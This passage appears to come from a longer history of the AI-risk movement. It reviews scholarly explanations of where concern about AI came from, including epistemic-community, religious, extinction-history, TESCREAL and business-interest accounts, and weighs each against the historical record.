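Most scholarly accounts of the movement try to explain where the concern about AI came from, which is a separate question from whether it is justified. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation, the statistic that Alexander used on his LessWrong surveys. Galton's opinions help explain what early statisticians chose to measure, but they don't make the arithmetic wrong. The origin of a belief counts against it only if people would have come to hold it whether or not it was true, and a critic has to examine their reasons to show that.

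Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against existential risk from AI. They name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception.

### A community with its own ways of knowing

An "epistemic community" is a group whose members share values and agree on which problems matter and what counts as good evidence, though they may work for different employers in different countries. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term in 1992 to explain how networks of experts, such as the scientists who studied the ozone layer, could influence governments.

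In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Their abstract lists four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another. For example, a student might read a forum, follow its career advice into a technology company, and then write research that another student finds on the forum.

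Very little of their evidence dates from before 2015. On episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said the team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. They also interviewed people in the field. The books Ahmed calls the community's canon include *Superintelligence*, but also Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The study therefore describes a community that had already grown and found rich patrons.

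Some of what Ahmed describes existed earlier. LessWrong was a forum from the start, and 80,000 Hours was giving career advice by 2014. Forecasting consisted mostly of surveys and personal guesses, such as the dates Legg gave Kruel. Prizes were rare, although Legg had won one. Ahmed also found that recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and that philanthropies and technology billionaires paid for much of the work. Thiel and Tallinn had already funded such work on a smaller scale.

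Ahmed also thought that many people were looking for somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. This fits what Karnofsky heard in 2013 about researchers who were afraid of looking unserious. It also helps explain why a forum mattered so much when few people elsewhere took the subject seriously.

The theory explains less well what members concluded. Hanson and Karnofsky argued in the same places as Yudkowsky and in much the same style, but disagreed with him. In 2014, only about one in six LessWrong users named AI as the most likely catastrophe. The theory also doesn't explain why people outside the community, such as Russell and Hawking, took up the concern, because it is about how a community holds together.

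On the podcast, Ahmed recommended the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes "public" effective altruism from "core" effective altruism and argues that causes that seem reasonable to outsiders, such as animal welfare, help to bring in more contestable ideas about AI. Tallinn's remark about "gateway drugs" fits this account well. But the movement's interest in AI was not well hidden. Yudkowsky had openly explained in 2009 that he taught reasoning partly to win support for his own cause, and 41% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2014 said they supported work on AI.

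### The distance from universities

How separate AI safety is from universities depends partly on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Under this definition, a professor who studies biased hiring software works on AI safety, and universities have always been part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with how people in the field often talk. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the term for a narrower community, which it calls "dynamic, yet insular", with its own vocabulary and sources.

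Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the separation between AI safety researchers and academia to both sides. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, said that until recently most academics considered researchers worried about extinction "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Many of the safety researchers had little patience with academic publishing. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which seems a long time to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

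In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

Working this way is fast, and anyone can read the results for free. But people who share funders, friends and houses can mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer, whose main funder is also one of the field's largest, describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI systems with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. According to the paper, researchers who are already worried may read too much into a machine's behavior, as earlier researchers did with apes.

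Between 2009 and 2014 the movement was only partly separate from academia. Bostrom worked at Oxford, a university press published his *Superintelligence*, and many academics responded when Chalmers presented the argument in a philosophy journal. Academics were evidently more willing to discuss the idea when it reached them in a familiar form, so their judgement of its merits does not fully explain their earlier silence.

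*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct in reply to Ahmed and colleagues. The code would require researchers to document their work, share their materials publicly and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders could check claims instead of relying on reputation. This would help with experiments on existing systems, but it would have done little for Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, because neither had data on self-improving machines to share.

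### The religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied an earlier and more hopeful group. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he read popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil and drew on his time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon. He found a pattern familiar from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world is about to give way to a perfect one and the saved receive new bodies. In the technological version, people escape death by moving their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that such promises helped win prestige and money for research.

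In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examines Roko's 2010 LessWrong post about a punishing AI and how the community reacted. She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with aims of its own as an example of "implicit religion", meaning beliefs or practices that work like a religion for people who may not consider themselves religious. According to its 2016 announcement, *dont read this post*, the paper was the first research from a project on AI and robotics at the Faraday Institute in Cambridge.

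Singler's title refers to Pascal's wager. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* sets out the comparison. Someone who believes in God loses little if God doesn't exist and gains everything if he does, while an unbeliever risks hell. In Roko's version, the future machine replaces God, and helping to build it replaces belief.

The resemblance is close, but few users seem to have taken the post very seriously, so it was a poor example of what the community believed. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would kill everyone, including those who believed in it or supported it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which cites Singler's work, describes LessWrong as only one of many "hubs" where people discuss such ideas.

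Most LessWrong users don't fit the pattern of conversion stories, devotion to founding texts and regular giving that one would expect if the movement worked like a religion. In the 2014 survey, most had not finished the Sequences, and most of those who answered the question about donations had given nothing. Tallinn, who spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky, does fit the pattern.

Scholars are still exploring the religious interpretation of the movement. In April 2026, the University of Toronto's *Seeking Alignment* brought together specialists in religion, law, media and computer science to discuss it.

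### Extinction as a modern idea

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked with Bostrom's institute, thinks that extinction and apocalypse are nearly opposites. In *X-Risk* (2020) he argues that a religious apocalypse gives history meaning, because it fulfils a purpose and somebody remains to judge what happened, whereas extinction fulfils no purpose and leaves nobody to find meaning in anything.

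Moynihan reads scientific, philosophical and literary texts from several centuries to find out when people became able to see human extinction as a permanent loss that they might have a duty to prevent. He argues that people long assumed nature would always contain minds and value, because beings like humans would reappear if humanity died out, or already lived on other planets. In his account, thinkers could see extinction as a permanent loss only once they gave up this assumption, from the Enlightenment onwards. Yudkowsky's claim in *Value Is Fragile* depends on the same change, since it makes sense only to someone who doubts that the universe will produce good things by itself.

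This is a good answer to the claim that fear of AI is just old religion in a new form. But Moynihan's subtitle, *How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, presents the danger as a discovery, so he too is partly taking a side. The changes he describes are also too slow to explain the years after 2009. Based on his history, we would correctly expect early warnings, such as Butler's in 1863, but it does little to explain who would join a forum or pay for an institute 150 years later.

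The philosopher Émile Torres, a severe critic of Bostrom, has also written a history of the idea of human extinction. Torres dates the present mood, in which people expect the worst dangers to come from future technology, to around the turn of the millennium. That fits the dates of works by Joy (2000), Bostrom (2002), Rees (2003) and Posner (2004). The mood would then predate LessWrong by several years.

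### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are better known for an account that links the movement to eugenics. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to go beyond human limits.
- **Extropianism:** the name of the organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism:** the singularity will help bring about a far better future.
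- **Cosmism:** people will merge with technology and spread through space.
- **Rationalism:** the ideas of the community around LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism:** people should look for the ways of doing the most good.
- **Longtermism:** the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously.

Jaiswal (2025), summarising Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that the two wanted to know what drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They describe a first wave of eugenicists, who tried to control which people had children, and a second wave from the 1990s, who hoped that biotechnology could improve people within a single generation. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, says in its own *The TESCREAL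 Bundle* that the prejudices of the first wave "remain widespread" among people trying to build AGI.

Torres had made an earlier version of the argument in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig in June 2023. One link to the first wave is the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Another is Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children. Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for such a trend to matter before other changes overtook it.

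In a 1990s email to the Extropians list, Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email in 2023, but Torres notes that he did not withdraw the claim. The email is strong evidence of what one important writer was willing to say, but it has no bearing on how hard it would be for a machine to improve itself.

If Gebru and Torres are right, the same people and donors should appear in several of the groups, and some of those who feared AI should also have tried to build it. The record supports both predictions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians list, and Musk, Thiel and Tallinn, whom Jaiswal names among the movement's supporters, gave money before or soon after 2014. The Singularity Institute originally aimed to create an AI, and Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that somebody other than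 Google should develop AI first, which fits the argument in *Whose Safety?* that fear of disaster can lead people to build the technology themselves.

The TESCREAL account is less good at explaining people who reached similar worries by other routes. Wiener was thinking about automation and nuclear war, Russell about his own field, and Horvitz had organised a panel of sceptical AI researchers. The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Longtermism also arrived too late to have started the movement, since Torres dates its emergence among effective altruists to the early 2010s.

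Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, just as American Republicans and Democrats have much in common that a medieval peasant would see. But people who share these assumptions can still hold different beliefs, and an effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The 2014 survey supports this, since many more effective altruists backed work on global poverty than work on AI. Brennan was writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

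Brennan and Torres also disagree about whether the concern depends on longtermism. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If each of them counts as much as a living person, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would be worth 10³⁴ lives, and almost any sacrifice could seem justified. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI usually think the danger is substantial and near, so their concern doesn't depend on such numbers.

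Estimates from the period mostly support Brennan. The median estimate among participants in the 2008 conference on catastrophic risks was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. With seven billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 350 million lives, not counting anyone yet to be born. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be seven lives, and the risk could be a priority only because of the number of people who might live in the future. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely the disaster is, which can't be settled by tracing where the ideas came from.

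### Science fiction, weak scholarship and business interest

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey that reached a wider audience in February 2026, focuses less on where concern about AI risk came from than on the quality of the arguments and the motives behind them. Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, argues that science fiction gave engineers ambitions and images, that scholars of existential risk built on vague terms and guesses, and that AI companies benefit from the result. In Grba's account, talk of catastrophe makes the companies' products seem powerful and supports rules under which only a few large firms could develop advanced systems. The survey draws mainly on other critics' work and includes no new interviews or archival research.

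Grba's best point is about Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that never made another major technological advance could belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. This is a judgement about what makes a future good, and no forecast could prove it correct. People who reject that judgement can still worry about extinction.

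The criticism of *Superintelligence* is less careful. Grba says Bostrom doesn't explain how a superintelligence would emerge, but the book discusses five routes to one. Grba also sees no reason why a program would make domination its ultimate purpose, but under instrumental convergence, power would only be a means to some other goal.

Science fiction helped to spread the concern, though not always in the way Grba suggests. Vinge wrote science fiction, and Russell's first widely read warning was a response to a film. But the story that brought the most people to LessWrong was a fantasy with no AI in it. The association with science fiction also put some people off. Joy had dismissed talk of intelligent robots because of it, and Pinker still did.

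The business explanation fits the 2020s better than the years before 2015. Most of the early money came from people who had grown rich from internet services such as Skype and PayPal, and AI companies did not lead the warnings. DeepMind's founders had more to gain than almost anyone from making AI seem powerful, and in 2011 one of them, Legg, publicly called AI his number one risk for the century. But he also feared that alarm among researchers could set off an arms race, which suggests he was not only trying to promote his company.
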